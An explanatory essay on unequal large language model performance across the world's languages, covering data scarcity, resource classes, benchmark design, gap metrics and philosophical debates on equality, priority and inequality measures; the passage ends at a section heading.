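# Unequal Performance of Large Language Models Across Languages and the Case for Serving All Languages Equally

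## Languages, training data and how a language gap is measured

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text from very large amounts of it, and can then answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that most major models do worse in languages other than English, especially those with little digital text, and fit the cultures of their speakers poorly. The language gap is the difference between a model's results on the same task in one language and in a reference language, usually English.

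### Speakers and text

Nobody has an exact count of the world's languages, partly because linguists disagree about where a dialect ends and a separate language begins. The reference catalogue Ethnologue lists 7,164 languages in use on its page *How many languages are there in the world?*. A Reuters story published by FBC News, *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* (2026), puts the number at roughly 7,500. By Ethnologue's count, 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, and roughly 40 percent of languages are endangered, often with fewer than 1,000 users left.

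Digital text is also concentrated in certain languages, but different ones. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) compared Dutch with Somali in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. Dutch had less than twice as many native speakers as Somali (about 29 million to 18 million) but more than 350 times as many Wikipedia articles (about 2 million to 5,500). The two main catalogues of labelled datasets held 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali. These datasets are collections of text or speech that people have marked up with the right answers, so that a program can learn a task from them.

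File sizes show the same mismatch. In the Wikipedia copies that *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists, English takes up 10.7 gigabytes, Hausa 108 megabytes, Swahili 54.4 megabytes and Tigrinya 1.1 megabytes. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but takes up 50.7 megabytes, less than the 85.4 megabytes of Minangkabau, another Indonesian language with far fewer speakers.

The World Bank estimates that 19 percent of people speak English, while 45 percent of web addresses lead to English pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) counted pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. Chinese accounted for 5.6 percent of the pages but 14.3 percent of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7 percent of the pages but 4.1 percent of speakers.

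Such counts are rough. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), from the survey firm W3Techs, reports English on 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, suspects that W3Techs assigns each site a single language and defaults to English when a site offers several. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT* estimates that this may make the reported English share roughly double the true one. Page-by-page counts of Common Crawl are less open to this objection, and they still put English at 42.1 percent. However, Common Crawl's language detector can recognise only 160 languages, so a page in any of the other seven thousand is either left uncounted or assigned to the wrong language.

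Money partly explains the mismatch. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found a moderate correlation (0.56) between the number of Wikipedia articles in a language and its speakers' share of economic output. Access to devices also matters. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of how researchers use that label, quotes work on Indigenous languages whose most valuable material comes from elders, who are the least likely to have a computer or phone to record it with. It also cites Quechua, which has millions of speakers in South America but still lacks the data for good language technology. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few labelled datasets or few tests, however many people speak it.

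### How a model is built, and where language enters

Developers build a model in stages, and the choice of languages affects each of them.

1. **Tokens.** A model does not read letters or words directly. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers derive the list of possible tokens from sample text, so frequent words in the sample's main languages tend to get a token each. Words from a language that is rare in the sample break into more pieces, which makes the same message longer for the model and often dearer for the user.

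2. **Pretraining.** The model then works through a very large body of text, guessing the next token again and again. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the correct tokens more likely. Grammar and facts come out of the same exercise. A model that sees little Tamil text therefore gets little practice in Tamil, and also misses whatever people have written down only in Tamil.

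3. **Instruction and feedback training.** After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers train it further on sample requests with good answers, and on judgements of which of two answers is better. If most of the requests and judges are English-speaking, the model gets most of its practice at being helpful in English.

*TokEval* (2026) pretrained small models to compare tokenisers. English web pages made up 36.9 percent of the training text, pages in 30 other languages 33.4 percent, and mathematics and computer code most of the rest. The amounts of text in the multilingual part followed what was available on the web, so it contained 266 times as much Russian as Tamil. The researchers kept this imbalance to mimic real training data.

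*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of each language its models train on. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) indirectly estimates the language mix of the pretraining data for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It had each model generate 100,000 passages and used the share in each language as the estimate. This works only to the extent that a model's unprompted output reflects its training data.

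There is even less public evidence about the feedback stage. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations linked to Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. English accounted for 76.3 percent of the sample, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9 percent of the world's internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. The sample reflects who visited one website, and a laboratory that hires its own judges could choose a different mix. But a developer who tunes a model to climb such a ranking is tuning it mostly to English speakers.

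### The six resource classes

Most researchers still use the scheme of Joshi and colleagues to describe how much data a language has. The scheme sorts 2,485 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, using two measures. The first is the number of labelled datasets in the two catalogues mentioned above. The second is the number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for the unlabelled text used in pretraining.

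| Class | Name | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Warlpiri (Australia) | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri (India, Nepal) | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu (South Africa) | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |

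Class 0 languages have virtually no text to train on. Class 1 languages have some raw text but almost no labelled data, while class 2 languages also have a small set of labelled data. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data. Class 4 languages have about as much raw text as the best-resourced languages but less labelled data. Classes 0 and 1 include 97 percent of the languages and about 2 billion speakers, so a language's class does not depend only on how many speakers it has.

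A language's class describes the data that particular catalogues held at a particular time, and it can mislead when read as a description of the language itself. When Ranathunga and de Silva redid the sorting with datasets from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4. They also point out that class 1 contains both Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and is available in Google Translate, and Gorontalo, an endangered Indonesian language that has 1 million speakers and is not available there.

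The scheme also predates today's models. *BYOL* (2026) proposes four tiers by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in many languages: up to 5 million words (extreme-low-resource), up to 2 billion (low), up to 100 billion (mid) and anything above that (high). The newest and widest index comes from Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*. It scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100, combining six ingredients:

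- presence in large text collections
- presence in multilingual models
- presence in benchmarks, the standard tests for models
- grammars
- dictionaries
- parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages

Of the languages, 73.6 percent score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. Fewer than 1 percent score above 75. Among the 1,882 languages that appear in both schemes, median scores still rise with class, from 7.7 in class 0 to about 95 in the highest class. The six classes therefore remain a fair guide to which languages have more resources, though an individual language's class is worth rechecking.

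Researchers usually use the term "low-resource" much more loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts in the main archive of language technology research and found it or a similar term applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers.

### Translated tests and native tests

Researchers measure a language gap by giving a model questions in several languages and counting the correct answers in each. The questions come from two kinds of source, and an invented Swahili example of each shows the difference.

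A **translated test** is a benchmark that people or machines have translated from its original language, usually English, into others. A typical item might be "Ni marekebisho gani ya Katiba ya Marekani yaliyokomesha utumwa?" ("Which amendment to the United States Constitution ended slavery?"), with four amendments to choose from. The model has to understand the question in Swahili, but the fact being tested appears in many English texts.

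A **native test** uses material that people originally wrote in the language being tested, such as school exams. A question might be "Shairi lenye mishororo minne katika kila ubeti huitwaje?" ("What is a poem with four lines in every stanza called?"), with the options tathnia, tathlitha, tarbia and takhmisa. The answer is tarbia. Pupils of Swahili literature learn these terms, but the terms may hardly appear in a model's training data if that data is mainly English.

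Several of the most widely used multilingual tests are translations. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) count Global-MMLU, MMMLU and MMLU-ProX among these and describe the knowledge in all three as centred on the United States. Their own benchmark uses questions originally written in each language. They worked with native speakers and regional associations to gather school and university examinations, professional certificates and local licence tests, including those for drivers. The benchmark has more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, and about 78 percent of the questions were previously unpublished.

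Translated tests have the advantage of using the same questions in every language, so a difference in scores has fewer possible causes. Native tests in two languages usually contain different questions, so a lower score in one may only mean that its questions were harder. Romanou and colleagues address this by attaching an English translation to every question, which lets them test a model on the same local question in both the original language and English.

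### Two measures of a gap

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a test correctly in English and 60 percent of the same test in Swahili. The simplest measure subtracts one score from the other:

gap in points = 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

The other common measure divides the Swahili score by the English one:

percentage of the English score = 60 ÷ 80 = 75 percent.

Both are correct, but they leave different impressions. "Three quarters as good as English" sounds tolerable, yet the Swahili speaker gets 40 wrong answers in every 100, while the English speaker gets 20. Guessing also distorts the percentage. Blind guessing on a four-option test earns about 25 percent. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 35 for Swahili and 55 for English, which lowers Swahili to 64 percent of the English level but keeps the gap at 20 points.

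### How the concern arose

Before chatbots, unequal performance across languages mainly worried specialists in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. Joshi and colleagues quantified the problem in a 2020 study. They questioned calling systems "language agnostic" when researchers had built and tested them on a handful of related languages, and urged other researchers to prioritize neglected languages.

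In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021; final version 2022) estimated how well the technology served people, rather than counting data, and weighted each language by the demand for it. They also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers on it better than the number of speakers did, and that papers covering more languages earned no more citations.

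The worldwide spread of chatbots after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 turned the language gap from a research problem into a matter of public services and development. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2025, ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries. They name language as one cause, alongside the price of mobile data, a lack of digital skills and scarce computing power. In September 2026, the signatories of the Gates Foundation's joint commitment *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* wrote that leading models effectively serve only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages.

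People who accept these facts still disagree about what to do about them. Some hold that every language community is owed equal service in availability, quality, price and local knowledge. Others would put the worst-served speakers first, or bring everyone up to an adequate level, even if English stays ahead. A third group expects better general models to close the gap without special effort for particular languages. A fourth argues that each community should decide whether its language goes into these systems, and on what terms.

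## The argument that every language community is owed equal service

Suppose a woman in Ethiopia asks a chatbot, in Amharic, how to appeal against a land registration. An English speaker with a similar question may be better off than she is in four respects:

- availability: whether the product accepts her language and answers in it, by voice as well as in writing if she does not read
- quality: whether the answer is as accurate and clear as the one an English speaker would get
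- price: whether the same exchange costs her the same
- local knowledge: whether the model knows how Ethiopian land offices work, or describes the procedure of an American county in good Amharic

Serving languages equally in one respect does not make service equal in others. A company can add a language to a menu without improving the model's answers in that language. A uniform price per token still makes the same message more expensive in languages that need more tokens to express it. A claim that a model "supports" a hundred languages may therefore mean only that they are available.

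### From unequal service to a duty of repair

Advocates of equal service rarely set out their reasoning formally. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, give a detailed academic version, and Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), an article from an international citizen-media network, gives a popular one. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Capable AI is becoming a condition of getting knowledge and services.
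2. Nobody chooses a first language, and switching to another is costly.
3. AI serves some languages badly because of choices that companies, funders and governments made.
4. Those who cause an avoidable disadvantage of this kind owe it to the people affected to repair it.

The conclusion is that those who build and fund AI owe every language community a service as good as the one English speakers get.

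The premise about access is partly a forecast. Khanna and Li describe language models as increasingly part of the infrastructure of education, commerce and government, but internet users in low-income countries still visited ChatGPT so rarely in 2025 that few of them can have depended on it. The harm from a bad answer also varies with the situation. Someone who gets a poor recipe in Hausa can look elsewhere, but an asylum seeker can't if officials rely on a translation program that garbles her account of why she fled. Khanna and Li warn that such errors can put lives at risk.

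The political philosopher Alan Patten (2001), in *Political Theory and Language Policy*, explains why public services are a special case. People who cannot understand what an office or a court tells them are less able to use their rights. Even fluent bilinguals may manage better in their first language when they are under stress or face technical vocabulary, as on a tax form. A government also cannot stay out of language as it can stay out of religion, because it has to offer its services in some language. So the premise already holds wherever a public body uses a model to deliver a service people need, but it is much less certain for chatbots that people use by choice.

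The premise about first languages is safer. Patten treats it as a plain social fact that most adults find a new language very hard to learn. According to Patten and Kymlicka's *Language Rights and Political Theory* (2003), even Philippe Van Parijs, a philosopher who welcomes a common language, would have its native speakers pay half of what others spend on learning it. However, many speakers of small languages already know a larger one well and can switch to it easily. Patten wrote in 2001 that translation was expensive, inconvenient and always imperfect, but language models have since made it far cheaper, at least between the languages they handle well.

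Khanna and Li mostly defend the premise about choices. They reject the idea that English dominates AI for technical reasons, and compare Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little digital content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence online. They trace such differences to colonial rule. That history includes much deliberate suppression of languages. Patten and Kymlicka recall that schools in colonial Kenya caned children for using their own language near the school, or made them wear a metal plate with the words "I am stupid".

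Khanna and Li's statistics are weaker than their examples. They scored 7,613 languages for vitality, based on the number of first-language speakers and how securely the language passes from one generation to the next. They also scored each language for "digitality", its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and an archive of language materials. They label 27 percent of languages "Invisible Giants", which they describe as having millions of speakers, high vitality and almost no digital presence. But by their stated rule, a language enters this group if it is above the median for vitality and below the median for digitality, and so many languages are tiny that one can be above the median for vitality without having millions of speakers. The shares they report also put 60 percent of languages above the median for vitality, which is impossible. Languages like Javanese must make up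 much less than 27 percent of the total.

They also find that the Invisible Giants lie disproportionately in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. This pattern fits a colonial explanation, but it fits present-day poverty about as well, and the two are hard to separate because colonial rule helped cause the poverty. Even if the colonial explanation is right, responsibility is shared among colonial administrations, later governments, publishers and universities, most of which never built a model. AI companies' own choices are narrower. They decide which text to collect or pay for, which languages to test, and whom to hire to judge answers. How much of the gap these choices explain is an empirical question.

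### Whether a company can owe a language anything

An obvious objection to inferring a duty from a choice is that no company owes speakers of every language a product. A publisher that prints only in Danish does not wrong Finnish readers, and it is not clear why a chatbot developer should be different.

One reply is that private firms have never been entirely free to choose which languages they use. Patten and Kymlicka point out that most states regulate these choices to some degree, for instance by requiring warning labels in certain languages. A French law of 1994 makes French compulsory in advertising and in formal communications between firms and their employees. But these rules mostly protect the official or majority language. They also show only that a legislature may impose language duties on firms, not that firms had those duties before the law imposed them.

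Khanna and Li also reply that institutions in rich countries collect data from communities in poorer ones, build models with it and sell the resulting tools back to them. They want part of the economic value to return to those communities. This is a good argument for serving communities whose text a company has used, but it gives the least support to speakers of languages with no text to collect, who get the worst service.

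Global Voices appeals instead to prominent developers' promises that AI will be an asset to humanity. Companies that say this invite people to hold them to it, but a slogan is a weak basis for expecting products in 7,000 languages.

The more convincing reply is that the duty falls on the institution that uses the model. A ministry that replaces its help desk with a chatbot already owes citizens a service they can understand. It can refuse to buy a model that fails some of them, or pay for the missing languages itself. The company's duty then comes from its contract, and nobody needs to prove that it already owed the speakers of those languages anything.

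The argument therefore depends most on the premise about access. Even a careless choice by a company does little harm to people who can easily do without AI. People who can't are owed a usable service, usually by their government, whether or not anyone is to blame for the gap. Who caused the gap mainly affects who should pay.

### What theories of language rights add

Patten names three interests that people have in the public use of their language. The first is communication. If that were the only one, the state could teach everyone the majority language and stop supporting the minority language within a generation or so. But many people also take service in their own language as a sign of respect, and many want their language community to survive. Public use helps it survive because parents are more likely to pass on a language they can see is viable. These two interests remain even after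 speakers become fluent in the majority language.

In his lecture *Social Justice and Language Policy in Taiwan*, Patten notes that more than 95 percent of Taiwan's citizens consider themselves proficient in Mandarin, although Taiwanese is the most common first language. A chatbot that works well in Mandarin would therefore meet nearly everyone's need to communicate. Speakers of Taiwanese, Hakka or an indigenous language might still want one that speaks theirs, but Patten does not think that attachment to a language is enough to establish an injustice. People also care about their cars and clothes, and nobody treats the make of a car as a matter of justice. In his view, injustice arises when public institutions burden some people's attachments more than others', or benefit them less. That test applies directly to a government chatbot that answers only in Mandarin, but only by analogy to a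 private company's chatbot.

The test also requires a decision about what to equalise. Patten imagines someone dividing $100 among four people. Giving each $25 treats them as equals, even if they end up with very different levels of well-being. He favours this equality of treatment as the default for languages and rejects the idea that institutions must make all languages equally successful. Advocates of equal service usually want something closer to equal results, such as answers that are as accurate in Amharic as in English. Dividing money equally would not produce equal results, because a language with little text needs more work to reach the same quality.

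Patten also defines equal treatment as roughly the same resources per speaker, so the resources for a language should depend on how many people speak it and what those speakers want. If AI developers followed this rule, Javanese would get more than 200 times as much as Icelandic. A language with 1,000 speakers would get 1/69,000 of the Javanese budget, which would hardly pay for testing a model, let alone building one. Patten's argument, the best-developed philosophical case for equal recognition, therefore gives strong support to large neglected languages but little to the smallest ones. A rival rule would require the same quality of service however many speakers a language has, which would mean very high spending per speaker on small languages.

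The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that individual freedom requires a range of meaningful options for how to live, which people find in the culture they grew up in. *Cultural Negotiations*, a paper on multiculturalism, summarises his conclusion that liberals should protect that background, including through official language rights for national minorities, while immigrant groups get rights of accommodation. Patten replies that this argument supports fewer languages than it seems to. A language with 2 million speakers can offer a full life as well as one with 80 million, and people who leave a shrinking language usually know the larger one already. In Wales, for example, fewer than 1 percent of people speak only Welsh.

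Patten thinks Kymlicka's argument is strongest when a language is about to fall out of use in an important area such as white-collar work, which would shut out people who speak nothing else. AI could conceivably cause this if office work comes to depend on tools that work only in larger languages. Smaller languages could then fall out of use in offices quite quickly. Patten was not writing about AI, so this is an extrapolation from his reasoning.

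Human rights look like a more inclusive basis, since everyone has them whatever the size of their community. The sociolinguists Tove Skutnabb-Kangas and Robert Phillipson have campaigned for linguistic human rights, and the movement has concentrated on a universal right to publicly funded primary education in the mother tongue. Patten and Kymlicka are sympathetic but doubt that such rights can achieve much. Existing declarations mostly protect people from interference, such as when they publish a newspaper in their own language, but are far less clear about what the state must provide. A right that has to fit every group, however small and scattered, will be modest. To Patten and Kymlicka, the right to schooling in the mother tongue also seems to be a conclusion that still needs an argument to support it. A human right to a chatbot in one's own language would face both difficulties, and would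 be harder to defend than a right to a court interpreter, which protects a fair trial.

### Being wronged as a knower

A different argument draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people as knowers. Khanna and Li apply two forms of it to language models. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about who a speaker is leads others to give her less credence than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice happens when gaps in shared concepts prevent others from understanding some people's experience.

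Khanna and Li take the related idea of language modelling bias from Helm and colleagues. It is a built-in preference for certain languages that makes a system precise about the languages of dominant groups but poor at expressing what matters to other groups. Hungarian speakers, for example, normally use one word for an older brother and another for a younger one. A program translating the English word "brother" into Hungarian has to pick one, and it can produce a sentence about an older brother who is three years younger than the speaker.

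*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) adds "hermeneutical access injustice", in which speakers of under-represented languages get different information from a model because its makers gave their language low priority.

Khanna and Li call it testimonial injustice when a model processes a Swahili message less well than the same message in English. The label fits badly, because they define the wrong as involving prejudice about identity, and a shortage of Swahili training text can produce the same result without prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice fits better, because it requires only a gap in the shared stock of words and concepts. In their isiZulu example, a model can do little to support scientific discussion in the language if its training text has no isiZulu words for dinosaurs or evolution.

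If this reason holds, equal service would require more than equal test scores. A model could score as well in isiZulu as in English on a translated exam and still mishandle ideas that isiZulu speakers use and English speakers do not. Supporting more languages or raising scores on the same exam would not fix that. Developers would need people from the community to tell them what is missing.

### Whether poor service makes a language decline

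Khanna and Li also expect AI to speed up the loss of languages through a feedback loop. The loop starts when a model answers badly in someone's first language and she writes to it in English or French instead. Less text then accumulates in her language, so the next model learns less of it and more speakers switch. Eventually parents see less reason to pass the language on.

Each link is plausible. Global Voices repeats an example from the magazine Wired, in which a request for an email in Tamil may produce a muddled draft in English, and suggests that such users may decide the tool is more trouble than it is worth. A similar retreat existed before AI. In what linguists call diglossia, people keep one language for family and friends and use another, of higher status, in public life. Patten and Kymlicka cite an estimate that about half of the world's languages disappeared in the past 500 years.

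There is very little evidence that AI adds to this decline. Khanna and Li compare the strength of languages offline and online, but their data cover a single point in time, with web pages from a November 2023 release, so they cannot show whether one affects the other. Some of their material is even evidence against such an effect. They cite a 2013 study by András Kornai, which found that a language's digital presence is largely independent of its strength offline. The languages they call Invisible Giants have almost no presence online, yet people still speak them and pass them on after decades of neglect on the internet. Chatbots might have a stronger effect, since they take over tasks that people used to do by talking to each other, but this is a guess. A proper test would follow bilingual families for several years and record which language they use with chatbots, at work and with their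 children as the models improve or fail to.

The evidence is better for a feedback loop that works through text. Global Voices, drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes websites in low-resource languages that are full of machine-translation errors. Some of the pages come from well-meaning people who cannot judge whether the translations are right. Developers then collect the pages as training data, so the data for these languages get worse even if no speaker switches to another language.

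Proving that the first loop exists would not settle whether it is unjust. Patten and Kymlicka summarise an argument by the philosopher Michael Blake, who distinguishes languages that die through oppression from those that change or die through people's free choices. Blake counts past and present discrimination as oppression, but not the mere fact that one language offers more opportunities than another. By this standard, a Quechua speaker who moves to Spanish because the Spanish chatbot is better has suffered no injustice, unless discrimination explains why the Quechua one is worse, as Khanna and Li believe it does. The feedback argument therefore depends on the premise about choices.

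### Equality among 7,000 languages

Full equality is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Patten and Kymlicka count about 2,000 languages with fewer than a thousand speakers each, and many languages have no written form. Khanna and Li cite a 2022 survey of 143 digital platforms that found full digital support for only 33 languages, and the survey covered tools much simpler than a chatbot.

Patten considered the same objection in the case of states. He replied that a country with too many languages to recognise them all could still recognise several, perhaps the most widely spoken or the most concentrated in one region. This would be no more arbitrary than recognising only one, and it would serve more people's interests. He also allowed the service to vary with the number of speakers, so that speakers of a small language might get primary health care in it but not every specialist. According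 to the Australian magazine Inside Story, his later book *Equal Recognition* similarly argues that no existing liberal state treats cultures even-handedly, but that states should move in that direction.

Applied to AI, this reply separates the gaps that nobody could close at a reasonable cost from those that persist because nobody has tried. No budget will give a language with 300 speakers a written record as large as that of English, but a large company can afford to test its model in Javanese, hire Javanese speakers to judge the answers, and charge the same for a message in Javanese as for the same message in English. The impossibility of serving all 7,000 languages equally does not excuse a company that does none of this.

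Most of what advocates ask for is of this feasible kind. Khanna and Li want datasets that communities govern and tests that cover more than majority languages. Global Voices asks developers to work with neglected communities and check outputs for accuracy and authenticity. Stanford HAI recommends subsidised computing, research in direct collaboration with speakers and fair rules on who owns the data. Meeting these demands would require far less than identical scores in every language. The demands also leave open which languages should come first. A commitment to equality does not settle whether a developer with money for one more language should pick the one with the most speakers, the one with the worst service, or the one where a small sum would make the answers usable.

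## Equality, priority or an adequate minimum: what should be made fair, and for whom

People who think equality between languages is the wrong goal would instead help as many people as possible, help the worst off first, or bring every language up to an adequate level.

An invented example shows where these aims conflict. A model serves three languages: A, with 1.5 billion speakers, B, with 100 million, and C, with 1 million. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as possible), the model scores 1.0 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.1 in C. Its developer can afford only one of two equally expensive plans. Plan B would raise the score in language B from 0.6 to 0.8, and plan C would raise the score in language C from 0.1 to 0.5.

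### Counting speakers or counting languages

Blasi and colleagues devised a measure that suits the first aim. They define a technology's utility in a language as its performance there divided by the best possible performance on the task. Where nobody knows the best possible performance, they use the best result in any language. Each language then gets a weight that stands for demand:

weight of a language = speakers^τ ÷ (sum of speakers^τ over all languages)

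M = sum over all languages of (weight × utility)

M runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where the technology is perfect in every language. The exponent τ (tau) sets how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight. The weight is proportional to the number of speakers when τ = 1, and is the same for every language when τ = 0, because any number to the power of 0 is 1.

In the example, M at τ = 1 is (1,500 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 1,601, or about 0.97. At τ = 0.5, the weights are proportional to the square roots of the numbers of speakers (38.7, 10 and 1), and M is about 0.90. At τ = 0, M is the plain average of the three scores, about 0.57, so the same model can look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on τ.

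The choice of plan also depends on τ. Plan B wins at τ = 1 and τ = 0.5, and plan C wins at τ = 0. They tie at a τ of about 0.15, where language B has twice the weight of language C but its gain is half as large. Plan C therefore wins only if τ is close to 0, which is awkward because individuals then count very unequally. At τ = 0, one speaker of language C counts as much as 1,500 speakers of language A. Even at τ = 0.5, one speaker of C counts as much as 39 of A.

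The priorities change just as sharply for real languages. Using results published up to 2021, Blasi and colleagues found that a τ near 1 favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, although existing technology already served them fairly well. Intermediate values favour widely spoken but badly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Oromo. A τ near 0 favours the languages of small communities, such as Itelmen in Siberia and Warlpiri in Australia.

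The argument for τ = 1 is that technology benefits people, not languages. Some engineers who favour treating languages equally also take this argument seriously. *UniMax* (2023) describes a way to choose training text as evenly across languages as possible without harmful repetition, and calls even treatment more equitable. But it also questions whether a language is the right unit, and suggests trying a method based on speakers' demand.

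Counting speakers has its own weakness. At τ = 1, an improvement of 0.01 for all 100 million speakers of language B counts as much as taking 1 million people from no service to perfect service, though many people would find the second far more important. M also assumes that usefulness rises linearly with test scores, which Blasi and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

### Measures of inequality and the problem of levelling down

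Since M takes no account of how benefits are spread at a given total, some researchers measure inequality directly. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance across a model's losses (a measure of its errors) in different languages. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For n languages it is:

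Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs of scores) ÷ (n² × average score)

The example gives (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (9 × 0.567), or about 0.35. Zero means all languages score the same, and a value near 1 means one language gets almost everything. Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient partly because it falls when a strong language loses and a weak one gains, and rises when someone adds languages the model cannot handle at all.

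Plan B would lower the Gini coefficient to 0.32 and plan C to 0.16. But the developer could also lower it to 0.26 by making the model worse, cutting language A's score from 1.0 to 0.6. That coefficient is lower than plan B's, although nobody gains and 1,500 million people lose. A model that scores 0.1 in all three languages has a Gini coefficient and variance of zero, which *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) calls "perfect parity" for a uniformly weak model.

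The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem central to the ethics of distribution. His 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians want equality for some other moral reason, usually justice, and object to how the inequality came about or to people's failure to correct it.

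Parfit's Levelling Down Objection targets the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, removing inequality must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would therefore be in one way better, even if it did nothing for the blind. Most egalitarians reply that they also care about well-being, so they would condemn the blinding all things considered. Parfit had anticipated this reply and objected that nothing about such a change is good. Parfit (2012) added that a moral theory has to be right about which facts count in an outcome's favour, as well as about the final verdict. Other philosophers are unconvinced, and Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

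For anyone choosing a measure, the practical lesson is easier to accept than the philosophical one. A measure of inequality should never be the only target, because a developer could hit it by damaging the best-served languages. One remedy is the welfare measure of the economist Amartya Sen, which combines the level of the scores with their spread:

Sen welfare = average score × (1 − Gini)

The example gives 0.567 × 0.647, or about 0.37. Cutting language A to 0.6 would reduce this to 0.32, so levelling down no longer improves the result. With three languages, the formula is a weighted average that gives five ninths of the weight to the worst score, three ninths to the middle one and one ninth to the best. Lowering any score therefore lowers the total, and a gain for the worst-served language counts five times as much as an equal gain for the best-served.

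Measures of inequality are also sensitive to missing data. Khanuja and colleagues tested models in English and the 22 languages that the Indian constitution officially recognizes. The best models had an average Gini coefficient of about 0.76, higher than the estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 that the researchers cite for world income. The coefficient hardly differed between models with quite different accuracy, so the researchers concluded that better models were not reducing inequality.

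Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that almost all of the measured inequality came from missing tests. Only 3 of the 23 languages had a test of logical inference, and only 4 had a test of question answering. If an untested language counts as zero, even a model that did equally well in every tested language would have Gini coefficients of 20/23 (0.87) and 19/23 (0.83). The reported values were 0.87 to 0.88 and 0.83, so no improvement in the models could have reduced the measured inequality much. Missing tests do put those languages at a disadvantage, but the remedy is to write the tests. *GlobalBench*, by Song, Khanuja and colleagues, later set up an expanding collection of tests for tracking progress across languages.

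### Priority for the worst off

Parfit's own alternative, the Priority View, avoids levelling down. It holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit compared being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of how low that person's own level is, whatever other people have.

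On the priority view, the moral concern is how badly off Amharic speakers are, rather than the gap between English and Amharic in itself. Making the English service worse would help nobody. Parfit imagined two populations that do not know of each other's existence, one at a level of 100 and the other at 200, and compared them with a world where everyone is at 140. Someone who holds the priority view can prefer the equal world despite its smaller total because raising people from 100 matters so much, without thinking that the inequality was bad.

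The Priority View does not specify how much extra weight the worse off should get, and the choice between plans B and C depends on that weight. Plan B gives 100 million people a benefit of 0.2 each, or 20 million units in total. Plan C gives 1 million people 0.4 each, or 0.4 million in total. Plan C is better only if a unit of benefit matters more than 50 times as much to speakers of C as to speakers of B. Someone who counts benefits to the worse off five or ten times as heavily would still favor plan B.

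The worst-served languages also may not have the worst-off speakers. Parfit mostly had in mind people who are worse off in their lives as a whole. A prosperous speaker of language C who is also fluent in A can use the chatbot in A, while a poor farmer who speaks only B cannot. Service can also vary within a language. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10 percent less useful to coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than to those in Kenya. A low score for a language is therefore only a rough sign of who needs help most.

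### Raising the worst score

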